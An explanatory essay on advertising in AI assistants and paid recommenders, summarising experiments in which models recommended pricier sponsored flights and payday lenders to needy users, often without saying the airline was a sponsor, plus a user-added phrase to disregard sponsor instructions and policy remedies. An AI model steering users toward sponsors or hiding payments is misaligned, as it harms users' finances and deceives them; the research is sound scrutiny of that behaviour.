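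## What advertising does to the answers of AI assistants

Unlike Trivago's users, someone who asks an AI assistant to suggest a hotel may get one name and a paragraph of reasons, with no other hotels to compare. Experiments show that many AI models will recommend a worse product if the company running them asks them to favour sponsors. OpenAI says it doesn't do this in ChatGPT, and the experiments don't test that claim.

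### How the ads run

ChatGPT shows ads on its Free plan and on Go, a cheap paid plan, but not on Plus or Pro. When the ads launched in February 2026, OpenAI ruled out ads for users it believed were under 18 and ads near sensitive topics such as health and politics. By August it was allowing some health and finance ads and had changed its ad rules four times since March, according to *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026).

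The ads are labeled and appear below the answer. OpenAI chooses them by auction, which Qiu and Mei (2026) describe in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* as a second-price auction weighted by relevance. It resembles the auction in which advertiser Y beat X with half the bid. Advertisers pay per click or per thousand views. OpenAI judges relevance from the conversation, the wording of the ad and the page it links to, and it may also use the person's past chats and responses to earlier ads. According to Osmundson (2026) in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, a language model interprets what the user wants over several turns. Many ads therefore appear at the second prompt or later, 66% of them according to Similarweb's *How ChatGPT Ads Are Reshaping Paid Search*.

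Although the conversation influences the ad, OpenAI promises, "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you." In *First Look at OpenAI Ads*, Battelle (2026) found the launch "harmless enough" but noted that the company reserves the right to add new ad formats and new ways of buying them.

Google sells ads around its AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear with some search results. Advertisers can't bid for these places separately, so Google fills them from its existing search and shopping campaigns, using its usual auction. The ads appear above the summary, below it or, in some countries, inside it. An ad inside the summary is closer to the answer than any ad in ChatGPT. Ads in Google's AI answers are concentrated in clothing and electronics (Southern, 2026, *Ads In Google AI Answers Concentrate In Apparel & Electronics*).

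Estimates of how often people see ads in ChatGPT vary with the questions researchers ask. Search Engine Land reports an ad on about one in five questions on the free plan. SE Ranking's *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries* finds that one in seven of the ads had nothing to do with the topic. A question about a newspaper subscription, for example, brought up an ad for a Texas electricity company. Such an ad is a nuisance, but people are unlikely to mistake it for advice. Search Engine Land also reports ads for direct competitors of the brand the user asked about, and these are more likely to change what someone buys.

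*Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026), a Brookings Institution article, examines who sees the ads on the free and low-cost plans. In a study released in August, the three researchers and Ro Encarnación used 91 simulated accounts. Lower-income users were more likely to see ads, and most of the ads were for consumer goods, according to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them*. People with little money are also less likely to pay for a plan without ads. If ads did make answers worse, poorer users would probably be harmed more.

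### Where influence can enter an answer

Payment can move an item up a ranked list, and a researcher can check for this by comparing two versions of the list. A written answer offers more ways to influence the reader, which Qiu and Mei sort into four tiers. The tiers are easiest to see in a single case, such as someone asking an assistant why they are always tired.

- **The product.** The answer names a particular brand of vitamin pill.
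- **The framing.** The answer dwells on vitamin deficiency and says little about sleep, which helps every company that sells vitamins.
- **The next step.** The assistant offers to look for supplements, or searches one shop and not another.
- **Preferences over time.** After months of such answers, the user comes to think of tiredness as something to treat with pills.

Qiu and Mei measure commercial influence against the no-payment baseline, as the change in the probability that the user ends up with a product.

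A little arithmetic shows why framing is harder to detect than a product mention. The chance that an answer names a brand is

(chance that the answer brings up the category) × (chance that it names the brand, once it has)

Suppose an assistant mentions supplements in 20% of its answers about tiredness and names a particular brand in half of those, so the brand appears in 10% of the answers. If a trade association pays to raise the 20% to 60%, the brand appears in 30%, even though the assistant is no more likely than before to choose it over rival brands. An auditor who checked only how the assistant compares supplements would find nothing wrong.

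Framing can also change minds without false statements. Qiu and Mei cite an experiment by Tohidi and colleagues (2025) in which AI-written articles shifted readers' views on policy by emphasising different accurate facts.

The choice of service matters most when the assistant acts for the user. If it plans a trip with Expedia and not Booking.com, the user never sees a hotel that only Booking.com lists. A conventional search engine that favours its own service usually still shows competitors somewhere. The influence may also come from ads that the assistant's owner didn't sell. Models often connect to outside tools through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and some of those tools put ads in the results that the model reads. *Ads for Agents* (2026) measures such ads across 101,363 connection points. An ad that a model reads doesn't necessarily affect its answer, though. According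 to Qiu and Mei, Allouah and colleagues (2026) found that AI shopping agents marked down products labelled "Sponsored" but favoured those the platform endorsed.

OpenAI, Google and Microsoft publicly describe only labelled product ads, the easiest kind to notice. Perplexity, an AI search company, went further and sold sponsored follow-up questions, but has reportedly phased them out.

### A flight to Mumbai

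*Ads in AI Chatbots* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models from seven families, including GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, to see what happens when sponsorship does reach the model. Each model acted as the assistant on a flight-booking site for a user who wanted to fly from New York to Mumbai. It could choose between two flights with similar schedules. One cost $500 to $699, and the other, from an airline that sponsored the site, cost $1,200 to $1,500.

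The researchers gave the models a mild instruction to favour sponsors. One version asked the model to "prioritize displaying flights from the following sponsoring airlines", which left it free to recommend either flight. They picked the sponsors at random in each trial so that a model's preference for a particular airline would average out. They ran 100 trials for each combination of model, type of user and reasoning setting (whether the model worked through the problem before answering).

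Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive sponsored flight more than half the time. The table gives the results for five well-known models. The last three columns come from a second experiment, in which the user asked to book the cheaper flight by name. The ranges cover the different user types and reasoning settings.

| Model | Recommended the sponsored flight | Brought it up when the user had chosen another | Described it more favourably, if brought up | Didn't say it was sponsored, if brought up |
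|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 100% | 93–97% | 35–38% |
| Qwen 3 Next | 70% | 31–99% | 53–77% | 61–76% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 81–94% | 18–51% | 81–99% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 66–93% | 3–34% | 65–74% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 56–90% | 0–4% | 95–100% |

The sponsored flight cost about $750 more on average. A traveller who always followed Grok's advice would pay about $620 more per trip than one who always took the cheaper flight, and one who followed Claude's would pay about $210 more. Claude's average combines two settings with very different results. With extended thinking, Claude never recommended the sponsored flight, so without extended thinking it must have recommended that flight in more than half of its answers.

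Developers have since replaced these models, so the percentages don't describe what people use now. The differences between models are more informative. Models of about the same age gave very different advice in response to the same mild request, so a site can't assume its chatbot will treat customers well just because another company's does.

Better instructions did not reliably help. Two rewordings of the request made no significant difference. Adding a sentence that told the model to act only in the customer's best interests made most models recommend the sponsored flight less often, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended it more, in many cases over 90% of the time.

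### The user's money and the site's money

Wu and colleagues described some users as well-off, such as a neurosurgeon, and others as less well-off, such as a fast-food worker. The models recommended the sponsored flight to the well-off users 64% of the time and to the others 49% of the time. The paper gives inconsistent figures for Gemini 3 Pro, but the gap is at least 47 points in all of them.

The two groups differed in more than money. The well-off users were going on holiday, to a concert or to a professional retreat, while the others were dealing with a landlord, a sick relative's care or trouble at work. A model could therefore have been responding to the urgency of the trip. But in another version, the researchers stated how much money the user had, from $400 to $200,000, and most models still adjusted to it.

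A neurosurgeon gets nothing for the $750, even if it matters less to them than to a poorer user. The models still recommended the expensive ticket 21% of the time on average to users who could afford only the cheaper one.

The gap between well-off users and others widened when models reasoned before answering. The rate of sponsored recommendations rose by about 17 percentage points for well-off users and fell by about 9 for the others, though the fall was within the margin of error.

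Wu and colleagues also varied the commission that the site would earn, from 1% to 20% of the ticket price. They modelled each choice as a weighing of three things:

log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = α + β × (cheaper price − sponsored price) / wealth + γ × commission in dollars

Log-odds express a probability as a number that can take any value, with zero meaning an even chance. Here α is the model's general tendency to favour the sponsor, β is the weight it gives to the cost to the user, and γ is the weight it gives to the site's income. Most models had a high α and responded to the user's wealth, but they responded much less consistently to the size of the commission.

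This bias differs from the one in Inderst and Ottaviani's model, where an adviser favours the higher-paying product more strongly as the gap between commissions grows. At a 1% commission, a site would earn about $13.50 on the sponsored ticket, and the user would pay about $750 more. Under the formula s = u + λr, with u and r in dollars, the recommender would choose that ticket only if λ were more than 55. At a 20% commission, a λ of 3 would be enough. A model that recommends the flight equally often at both rates is following an instruction to favour sponsors, largely regardless of what they pay, so the formula's limit on harm doesn't protect users here.

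### What the models left out

In the second experiment, the user had already chosen a flight and wanted to book it. Every model sometimes brought up a sponsored flight anyway, though it cost about twice as much. Mentioning an alternative isn't harmful in itself, since a shopper may be glad to hear of one.

The researchers found no false statements about prices, durations or stops, but the models often left out information. Across the models, 65% of the answers that mentioned the sponsored flight didn't say that its airline was a sponsor, and 21% left out its price. Mostly weaker models, such as GPT-3.5, omitted the price. Claude 4.5 Opus always gave the price and almost never praised the sponsored flight, but it was among the least likely to mention the sponsorship. The instructions didn't ask the models to reveal or hide the sponsorship, so a site that wants disclosure would have to ask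 for it.

### Homework and payday loans

In a third experiment, Wu and colleagues told models to promote certain sponsors when they believed this was necessary for the user's benefit. Some users asked for help with a maths problem, and the sponsors were study services such as Chegg. Every model tried to solve the problem itself rather than withhold help to send the user to a sponsor. Several also advertised the service, including Grok 4.1 Fast in 47% of its answers and Claude 4.5 Opus in 25%. GPT-5.1 never did.

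Other users were short of money, including one who couldn't pay the rent and another who needed insulin for a younger brother. The sponsors were two payday lenders, which make short-term loans at very high cost. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never suggested them, but each of the other nine models tested did at least 60% of the time.

That result is more worrying than the one about flights because the instruction was weaker. A model that followed it literally would have mentioned the lenders only if the user's interests required a loan. Asking the landlord for more time might have been better advice, but no sponsor pays for that advice.

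### The same tests on twelve other models

Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the experiments on ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, and on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 47% of the time on average, ranging from 17% to 81%, and the two OpenAI models recommended it 53% of the time. All ten open-weight models recommended it more often to well-off users.

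In tests of GPT-3.5 Turbo, they also varied the user's wealth and the commission. With a 1% commission, the model recommended the sponsored flight to 15% of users who had $500 and to 93% of those who had $200,000. Raising the commission to 20% never changed the rate by more than 7 percentage points.

The match with the original study is looser than Maier and colleagues suggest. They compare their α of 0.81 for GPT-3.5 Turbo with the original's 0.86. But the original figure appears to be a probability, while theirs is in log-odds and corresponds to a probability of about 69%.

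The measurements also depend on which model classifies the answers. Both teams used GPT-4o. When Maier and colleagues had two other models classify the same answers, the share recommending the sponsored flight rose from 47% to 65% with one and 71% with the other. GPT-4o classified 33% of answers as hiding the sponsorship, while one of the other judges classified only 5% that way. The differences between the models tested are therefore more trustworthy than any single percentage, and the figures on concealment are the least certain.

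Maier and colleagues then tested what a user could do about it by adding one short request to the user's message and counting how often the models still recommended the sponsored flight.

| What the user added | Ten open-weight models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard any instruction to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
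| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0% |

The paper's title attributes the result to the table, but the winning request also told the model to pick the cheapest flight, and asking for that without a table worked nearly as well. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a table alone would help. "Cheapest" is also an easy rule to give for two similar flights, while a person choosing a laptop or a pension may not know what rule to give. The request could bring back the cheaper flight because the model could see both, but it couldn't have done so if the site had removed that flight before the model saw the list.

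The payday-loan result was even starker than in the original. The open-weight models mentioned payday lenders or their loans in 958 of 1,000 answers, and the OpenAI models did so in all 200. The researchers counted every mention, including warnings. They checked 30 answers by hand and estimated that this inflated the count by less than 2%, but a sample of 30 is too small to establish a figure that low. They did not try any of the added requests in this test, so it is unknown whether a careful user could avoid the lenders. Someone who urgently needs money is also unlikely to think about how to phrase a question.

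### Whether people notice

Two studies that Qiu and Mei summarise suggest that users are a weak defence against advertising in AI assistants' answers. Tang and colleagues (2025) found that 49% of users couldn't detect ads woven into an assistant's answers. Salvi and colleagues (2026) found that persuasion by a language model nearly tripled the rate at which people chose sponsored products.

Qiu and Mei add that people can rate answers with ads woven into the text as at least as helpful as answers without them. A company that monitored only user satisfaction might therefore see no problem. *Ads for Agents* cites earlier research that found people often don't recognise the ad even when the answer discloses it.

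In these studies the researchers wrote the ads and prompts themselves, so the results show what ads woven into answers can do but don't measure the effects of existing ads. ChatGPT's ads appear outside the answer and are labeled, which should make them easier to spot.

The way ChatGPT words its recommendations may still make people more likely to trust and act on them, whether or not money has influenced them. Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026), in *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, sent 117 real shopping questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Google Search in September. When ChatGPT recommended a product, it expressed a preference in the first person, such as "my pick", 79% of the time, compared with 7% for Gemini and 2% for Google's AI Overviews.

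### Why a neutral baseline is hard to find

Wu and colleagues put the sponsorship into the models' instructions, so their results don't show that OpenAI does the same. Their experiment is closer to a chatbot on a travel site, which may earn a commission on each booking, than to ChatGPT, since OpenAI says it keeps ads out of ChatGPT's answers. They also don't report a run without sponsors. The two flights were similar and differed in price by $750, so without sponsors the models would presumably have picked the cheaper one nearly every time, but for most real questions nobody knows what the assistant would have said without the money.

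Assistants favour some brands even when nobody has paid for it. *The Popular Get More Popular* (Monaco, Lenti and Pierri, 2026) covers 19,200 answers to shopping questions in Italy from GPT-5.5, Gemini and Perplexity. The study ranked 1,176 brands by how often people searched for them on Google. Brands in the most popular fifth appeared in the answers, or among their sources, 1.4 to 2.8 times as often as the average brand. Letting the models search the web didn't reduce this advantage.

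Popular brands may be popular because they are good, so the researchers also tested whether the name alone mattered. They gave four models five product pages to rank, and changed only the names on one page. On a scale where 1 is best, that page ranked 3.21 on average with its real brand and product name, and 3.65 with invented names. Rewriting the page in a style meant to appeal to AI models, without changing any facts, improved its average rank by only about 0.02 places. The same bias was stronger in the test of skincare products with invented brands.

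A preference for known names isn't always a mistake. A careful shopper might also prefer a familiar insurer to an unknown one that makes identical promises, since the familiar one is more likely to pay a claim. But because of this preference, an advertiser's frequent appearance in ChatGPT's answers doesn't show that advertising influenced them. Large companies buy more ads, and they would have appeared often anyway. Models also tend to recommend their own makers' products, which complicates the comparison.

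The answers also change from one attempt to the next. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues asked each question three times and, for each pair of answers, calculated the share of all the products named that appeared in both. ChatGPT's average was 0.178, about what two lists of ten products would score if they shared three. Its repeated answers differed from each other about as much as they differed from Google's AI Overviews. The researchers counted "iPhone 14" and "Apple iPhone 14" as different products, so the true overlap is somewhat higher.

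A single surprising recommendation is therefore weak evidence that an advertiser paid for it. If an assistant recommends a Samsung phone to someone who sees ads and an iPhone to a friend who doesn't, the ads may not be the reason, because one person asking twice could easily get both answers.

Any test of OpenAI's claim has to use the ChatGPT that consumers use, even though the interface OpenAI provides for software developers is easier to test. When Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues sent the same questions to both at nearly the same moment, the two shared only 12% of the websites they cited, on average.

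### How to test OpenAI's claim

Free ChatGPT users can turn ads off, so researchers could test whether ads affect the answers. They could create a few hundred free accounts, turn ads off in a random half, and ask all of them the same shopping questions at the same times. They would then check whether companies that advertise on ChatGPT appear more often, or are described more warmly, in the answers of accounts with ads. Paid accounts would be a poor comparison, since a paid plan may give access to different models.

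Because the answers vary, the test would need many of them, especially to detect a small effect. If a brand appears in 20% of the answers from accounts without ads, researchers would need about 300 answers from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 30%, and about 6,500 from each to have the same chance of detecting a rise to 22%.

Counting brand names would catch only the first of Qiu and Mei's tiers. To detect framing, researchers would also have to record whether the answers suggest buying anything, which alternatives they mention and which risks they leave out. In the example of the tired user, researchers would count how often the answers mention supplements at all.

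If OpenAI trained a single model to favour advertisers and gave it to everyone, accounts with and without ads would get equally distorted answers, so comparing them would not reveal the influence. To detect it, researchers could recruit 200 small companies, pay for a random half to advertise on ChatGPT, and track how often each company appears in its answers before and after. Because the split is random, the two halves should otherwise change in the same way. If the advertisers' appearances increased more than the other companies', the ads would be the likely cause, though the effect might be indirect. For example, customers might find a company through its ads and then review it online.

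## Whether disclosure, separation, reputation and bans keep recommendations honest

Few users will test their recommender with hundreds of accounts, so they depend on other checks to keep it honest. The risk of losing users may discourage a recommender from skewing its results. It can also disclose the payments it takes or keep its ad sales separate from its ranking. Lawmakers can ban a payment or require the recommender to act in the user's interest. Critics and defenders of paid recommendations agree that incentives can be checked, but disagree about how well these checks work.

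### Reputation

A recommender that misleads a user risks losing that user's future business. Steering still pays when

g > n × m × V

Here g is the extra money the recommender earns by steering one recommendation, n is the chance that the user notices, m is the chance that a user who notices leaves, and V is the profit the user's future business would have brought. If users can't notice, can't leave or wouldn't have come back anyway, the right side is zero and reputation offers no protection.

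The table compares three recommenders, using invented numbers.

| | Gain from steering (g) | Chance of noticing (n) | Chance of leaving (m) | Future profit (V) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel site | €5 | 8% | 50% | €150 | €6 |
| Pension adviser | €800 | 5% | 80% | €4,000 | €160 |
| AI assistant | €1 | 2% | 25% | €100 | €0.50 |

On these numbers, only the hotel site has a reason to be honest, and the margin is small. If 6% of travellers noticed instead of 8%, the expected loss would fall to €4.50 and steering would be profitable. Travellers can switch sites in a minute, and many book often enough to be worth keeping as customers. But they notice a dirty room much more easily than a better hotel on the fifth page of results. Trivago's users mostly clicked on the offer shown in green, even with cheaper ones right beside it. The practice lasted almost three years, and a regulator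 took Trivago to court over it.

A pension adviser has much less to lose, because most people retire once. Any future business at stake would come mainly from the client's friends and relatives. A client may need twenty years to find out that an annuity was a poor choice, and usually can't undo it. In Chile, the extra $800 that an adviser could earn on savings of $100,000 was certain and immediate.

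People may use an AI assistant every day, which makes each of them valuable to the company but also gives it more chances to steer them. Steering is hard to notice here too, since about half the users in one experiment couldn't detect ads woven into the answers. However, the table leaves out public exposure, which matters more for a large assistant than for an adviser because millions of people use the same system, and a researcher who catches it steering can tell all of them at once. Suppose a proven case would drive away 2% of a company's 100 million users, each worth €100. The company would lose €200 million, and if the chance of exposure were 10%, it would need 20 million steered sales at €1 each to make the risk worthwhile. Reputation protects users better when outsiders can run tests.

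Recommenders can also lose their reputation for taking money, whether or not it biases their advice. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* cites research finding that patients who believe doctors accept gifts from drug companies trust doctors significantly less. This gives doctors a reason to refuse gifts. But if patients react to the gift and can't judge the prescription, a doctor who takes gifts without letting them affect prescriptions loses as much trust as one who is swayed by them.

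### Disclosure

Nearly every policy on conflicts of interest relies on disclosure, as Loewenstein, Cain and Sah note in *The Limits of Transparency*. The idea is that people who know about a payment will take it into account.

In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested disclosure by asking volunteers to guess the value of jars of coins with help from advisers who had seen the jars up close. Some advisers earned more when the guesses were high. Disclosing this conflict of interest led advisers to give more biased advice, and the volunteers didn't discount it enough.

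Suppose a fair price for a used car is €10,000, and the buyer's adviser secretly earns more if the buyer pays more. The adviser suggests €11,000, and the buyer pays it. Now suppose the adviser has to disclose this incentive and suggests €12,500. The buyer, now wary, takes off €1,000 and pays €11,500. The buyer pays €500 more after disclosure because the adviser raised the suggested price by more than the buyer discounted it.

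Cain and colleagues give two reasons why advisers might exaggerate more after disclosing. Advisers who expect the client to discount their advice can inflate it to compensate. They may also feel that warning the client has fulfilled their duty and left them free to exaggerate. In *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) tested both explanations in further experiments and found that each can lead advisers to give more biased advice.

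Other experiments have found that disclosure works, or that feedback, penalties and professional norms reduce its bad effects. Cain and Banker (2020) reply in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that disclosure tends to work in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Clients outside the laboratory rarely get such a clear signal. The agents in Moore and colleagues' experiments, for example, gave slanted estimates while trying to be impartial. An adviser like that could disclose a payment and sincerely say that it makes no difference.

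### Labels on restaurant ads

Labels on search ads have done better. Sahni and Nair (2020), in *Sponsorship Disclosure and Consumer Deception*, describe an experiment on the restaurant app Zomato, which the 2016 draft, *Native Advertising, Sponsorship Disclosure and Consumer Deception*, sets out in detail. It ran for about six weeks in 2014 and covered 265,975 people and 622 restaurants. Zomato randomly divided its users into six groups of about 44,000. One group saw no ads. The other five saw the same ads in the same places in their search results, with these differences:

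- no label at all
- a label reading "Ad"
- a label reading "Sponsored"
- the "Ad" label plus a bright highlight around the listing
- the "Sponsored" label plus the highlight

Sahni and Nair treated the highlighted ads as the case in which nobody could miss that the ad was paid for. If people reacted to ordinary labels as they did to highlighted ones, the ordinary labels were working, but if they reacted as they did to unlabeled ads, the ordinary labels were misleading them.

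Ads raised visits to a restaurant's page on the app by 41% and calls to the restaurant by 67%. People called about equally often whether or not the label was highlighted, and whether it read "Ad" or "Sponsored". They called more often when the ad had an ordinary label than when it had none. So the labels don't seem to have misled anyone, and they helped the advertisers. This fits Nelson's argument that buyers can learn something from a seller's willingness to advertise.

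The extra calls came almost entirely from people who saw the ad, kept looking, and later clicked on the restaurant's ordinary listing. If a disguised ad had tricked people into clicking and then calling, the extra calls should have come from those who clicked on the ad.

The experiment could have missed a moderate difference between labels, because only about 1.1% of users visited an advertised restaurant's page, or roughly 490 people in each group, and fewer still called. Calls also don't measure whether users had better meals. The ads were unusually relevant, since they matched the user's location and the kind of search, such as home delivery, and Zomato didn't show them to people who filtered by cuisine. Sahni and Nair warn against applying the results to ads that are annoying or out of place.

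The wording of a label can matter in web search. Sahni and Nair describe an experiment by Edelman and Gilchrist (2012) in which 723 people searched the web. Those who saw the label "Paid Advertisement" clicked on about 25% fewer ads than those who saw "Sponsored links" or "Ads". Sahni and Nair also cite a survey in which only 42% of people understood the difference between sponsored and unsponsored results.

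### Why the two settings give different answers

The coin experiment tested how both advisers and the people they advised reacted to disclosure, and disclosure changed the advice. The Zomato experiment tested only how users reacted, because Sahni and Nair kept the listing and its position the same and varied only the label. Labeling ads might lead a platform to show more of them, but the Zomato experiment couldn't have detected that.

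Users could also check the restaurants for themselves. Each restaurant's page had a menu, photos, ratings and reviews, while the people guessing at coins had little besides the advice. A warning about bias is more useful to someone with another source of information than to someone who can only guess how biased the advice is.

Finally, the label on Zomato applied to one listing, so users could compare it with the rest of the list, whereas an adviser's disclosure applies to everything the adviser recommends. A client who hears that an adviser earns commission can't tell which parts of the advice to ignore.

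ChatGPT's labelled ads, which appear below the answer, are closer to the Zomato case, while a chatbot that follows an instruction to favour sponsors is closer to the adviser. Disclosure might make the people who write the chatbot's instructions feel free to exaggerate, even though it wouldn't have that effect on the software itself. A company that posts a notice saying "answers may reflect our partnerships" could become more comfortable with stronger instructions to favour the partners.

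In economic theory, disclosure also changes what sellers pay advisers. This usually helps when the adviser cares little about whether the product suits the customer, but it can hurt when the adviser cares a lot.

### Separation

Newspapers have long kept the people who sell ads away from the people who write the news. Sahni and Nair note that clear separation is seen as essential to a newspaper's credibility and its advertising business. A recommender can do the same by hiding what sellers pay from the ranking team, barring the ads team from asking for ranking changes, and giving the two teams different managers and targets. This separation keeps r out of the ranking system, so λ in the formula s = u + λr has no effect.

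Separating ranking from revenue blocks direct payment for rank, but revenue goals can still influence the page's layout and the product's design. Separation wouldn't stop ads from filling the top of Amazon's pages, Google from setting targets for searches, or Booking.com from leaving out hotels without a contract.

Even when the ranking team is separate from the ad business, ads can also affect rankings by changing what users do. Zomato ranked restaurants by its own measure of popularity. Suppose such a measure counts visits to a restaurant's page, and two equally good restaurants each get 1,000 visits a month. One buys ads, its visits rise by 41% to 1,410, and it moves above the other in the organic results. The ranking team has ranked the advertiser higher because of the payment without knowing about it. Excluding visits that came from ad clicks wouldn't fully solve this, since much of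 the benefit on Zomato came through the ordinary listing. The team would have to exclude visits from everyone who had seen the ad.

Completely separating two businesses is a stronger measure. Loewenstein and colleagues cite the rules that separated accounting firms' auditing from their consulting. Those rules removed one reason for auditors to please the companies they audit, but those companies still pay the auditors' fees.

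### How an outsider could check the wall

Outsiders can rarely check whether a company keeps its recommendations separate from its advertising business. The FTC could when it investigated LendEDU, a website that compared student loans and other financial products. LendEDU described its rankings as objective and said that payments from advertisers didn't affect them. The FTC alleged in 2020 that LendEDU sold the rankings to the highest bidder. According to the legal news site Mondaq, the agency found several emails between LendEDU staff and advertisers that tied a company's rank to what it paid per click.

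LendEDU also had 126 reviews on Trustpilot. The FTC alleged that the company's employees, or their relatives, friends and associates, had written or made up 90% of them, all with five stars. If so, a customer checking LendEDU's reputation there would have found mostly praise from people connected to the company.

When LendEDU learned of the investigation, it added a notice suggesting that payments might affect its ratings. Kelley Drye's *New FTC Settlement Targets Fake Ratings and Reviews* reports that the FTC thought this wasn't enough. LendEDU agreed to pay $350,000 and to stop making such claims, and the FTC made the order final after public comment.

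Emails can prove that a company doesn't keep ads separate from ranking, but showing that a separation works takes more evidence. An auditor with access to the system could change what a seller pays in a test copy and see whether its rank changes. This would detect a direct effect of payment, but not an indirect one, such as when a restaurant ranks higher because its ads have made it popular. To detect that, the auditor would have to compare sellers who advertise with similar ones who don't, or have the company switch off ads for a random group of sellers and track their organic rank over several months. The auditor would also need the ranking team's targets, the results that decided which changes to launch, and any requests from the ads team. Google's emails were informative because they contained such requests.

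### Banning the payment

Lawmakers can ban the payment itself. Since 31 December 2012, British rules have barred companies that sell investment products from paying commission to advisers for new recommendations. The client and the adviser agree on a fee instead.

The change made the cost of advice visible and was hardest on people with little to invest. A £1,500 fee takes 1.5% of a £100,000 pension but 15% of £10,000 in savings. Under commission, clients who paid nothing up front had paid through product charges, and large investors had covered part of the cost of advising small ones.

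Sales shifted away from the products that had paid the highest commissions, and fund companies began offering versions of their funds with no commission built into the charge. We would expect this if the commissions had been influencing advice. But around the same time, several large banks cut back advice for ordinary customers, and more people bought investments without advice.

It is hard to tell how much of this the ban caused. The same reform required advisers to have higher qualifications, which led some to retire, and banks were facing large fines for past bad advice. British brokers can still earn commission on mortgages and life insurance, which gives them a reason to recommend those products.

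Fees can also bias advice. Many advisers charge a percentage of the money they manage, such as 0.5% a year. At that rate, an adviser loses £500 a year if a client withdraws £100,000 to pay off a mortgage. The ban removed advisers' reason to prefer one fund over another, but not their reason to prefer funds over everything else, as the third view of paid recommendations would predict.

Losing advice can also raise annuity prices for people who never used it. Insurers lose money on annuity buyers who live a long time. If advisers persuade people of ordinary health to buy annuities, the price reflects an average lifespan. Without advisers, a larger share of buyers may expect to live long, and insurers would have to raise the price for everyone.

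The European Union has a narrower ban. Since 2018, advisers who call themselves independent, and managers who invest on a client's behalf, may not keep commissions. Other advisers may keep them if the payment improves their service and doesn't stop them from acting in the client's interest. In 2023 the European Commission considered banning all commissions but decided against it after opposition from banks, insurers and some governments, including Germany's. The Commission argued that a sudden ban would be too disruptive and proposed one only for sales made without advice. The European Parliament and the member states' governments then dropped that as well. Sellers had argued that many people would go without advice if commissions were banned. That fear is reasonable in countries where people buy most of their investments from their bank and few are used to paying for advice, though these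 sellers had commissions to lose.

### A duty to the client

Another approach keeps the commission but makes bad advice riskier for the adviser. A fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act in the client's best interest, does this in Inderst and Ottaviani's model by raising w, the adviser's loss from recommending an unsuitable product.

In the earlier example with commissions of 60 and 20, doubling the penalty w from 100 to 200 cuts the share of customers who lose a suitable product from 4% to 1%, provided the sellers don't respond by widening the gap between their commissions.

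Complying with a duty also costs money. If the paperwork costs a firm $20,000 a year, that is $20 a client for a firm with 1,000 clients and $200 for one with 100. Small firms may leave the market, including some that gave good advice.

*Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice* (Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi, 2025) tries to separate these two effects using US annuity sales, since states differ in whether brokers owe clients this duty. It models how firms decide whether to enter the market and what advice to give. The duty both made low-quality advice more expensive to give and raised firms' fixed costs. In the paper's simulations, each further tightening of the duty improved the quality of advice. This counts against the worry that a strict duty would drive out good advisers and leave the bad ones, though results for rules stricter than any in the data depend heavily on the model's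 assumptions. The improvement also doesn't help people who stop getting advice.

Without a fiduciary duty to their clients, brokers who sell annuities have plenty of reason to misbehave. In *Conflicting Interests and the Effect of Fiduciary Duty*, Egan, Ge and Tang studied variable annuities, whose value depends on investments. Americans hold over $2 trillion in them, and brokers' commissions range from nothing to more than 10% of what the client pays in. Sales responded about four times as strongly to brokers' financial interests as to investors'.

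### The law on paid ranking

In most markets a recommender owes its users no duty of this kind, and the law mainly requires it to disclose payments. Since May 2022, EU consumer law has treated it as unfair in all circumstances to show search results without clearly disclosing ads and payments made specifically for a higher rank. The rule covers a hotel that pays extra commission for a boost. It doesn't clearly cover a site that charges every hotel the same rate and ranks by expected income, because the money affects the order but no hotel has paid specifically to move up. Other EU rules require platforms to explain the main factors behind their rankings, including whether payment can influence them, and forbid the largest platforms from ranking their own services above rivals'.

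On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), which would replace the directive that contains the list but keep the list. Because the Act would apply directly in every member state, the Commission could itself enforce it in large cross-border cases, with fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide turnover. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the proposal would also ban website designs likely to deceive or manipulate consumers and require influencers to mark every paid post as an "advertisement" or "commercial collaboration". The Parliament and the member states have yet to take positions.

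EU lawyers disagree about how far any of this applies to AI assistants. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) leaves open whether the proposed act would protect people who use AI agents. The law firm Hogan Lovells reports that two Italian regulators disagree about whether the Digital Services Act covers such agents. Hirst (2026) reports that the Commission is considering whether to extend the Digital Markets Act, which governs the largest platforms, to chatbots.

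The United States has no law specifically about paid rankings, so the FTC relies on a general ban on deceptive practices, which forbids companies from misleading reasonable consumers about something that would affect their choices. In letters to search engines in 2013, it wrote that ranking a result on the basis of payment "is a form of advertising", which users should be able to tell apart from ordinary results. LendEDU's main offence was saying that its rankings were objective. Public promises therefore have some legal force. A company that says ads don't influence its answers, as OpenAI does, could face a similar case if ads did influence them.

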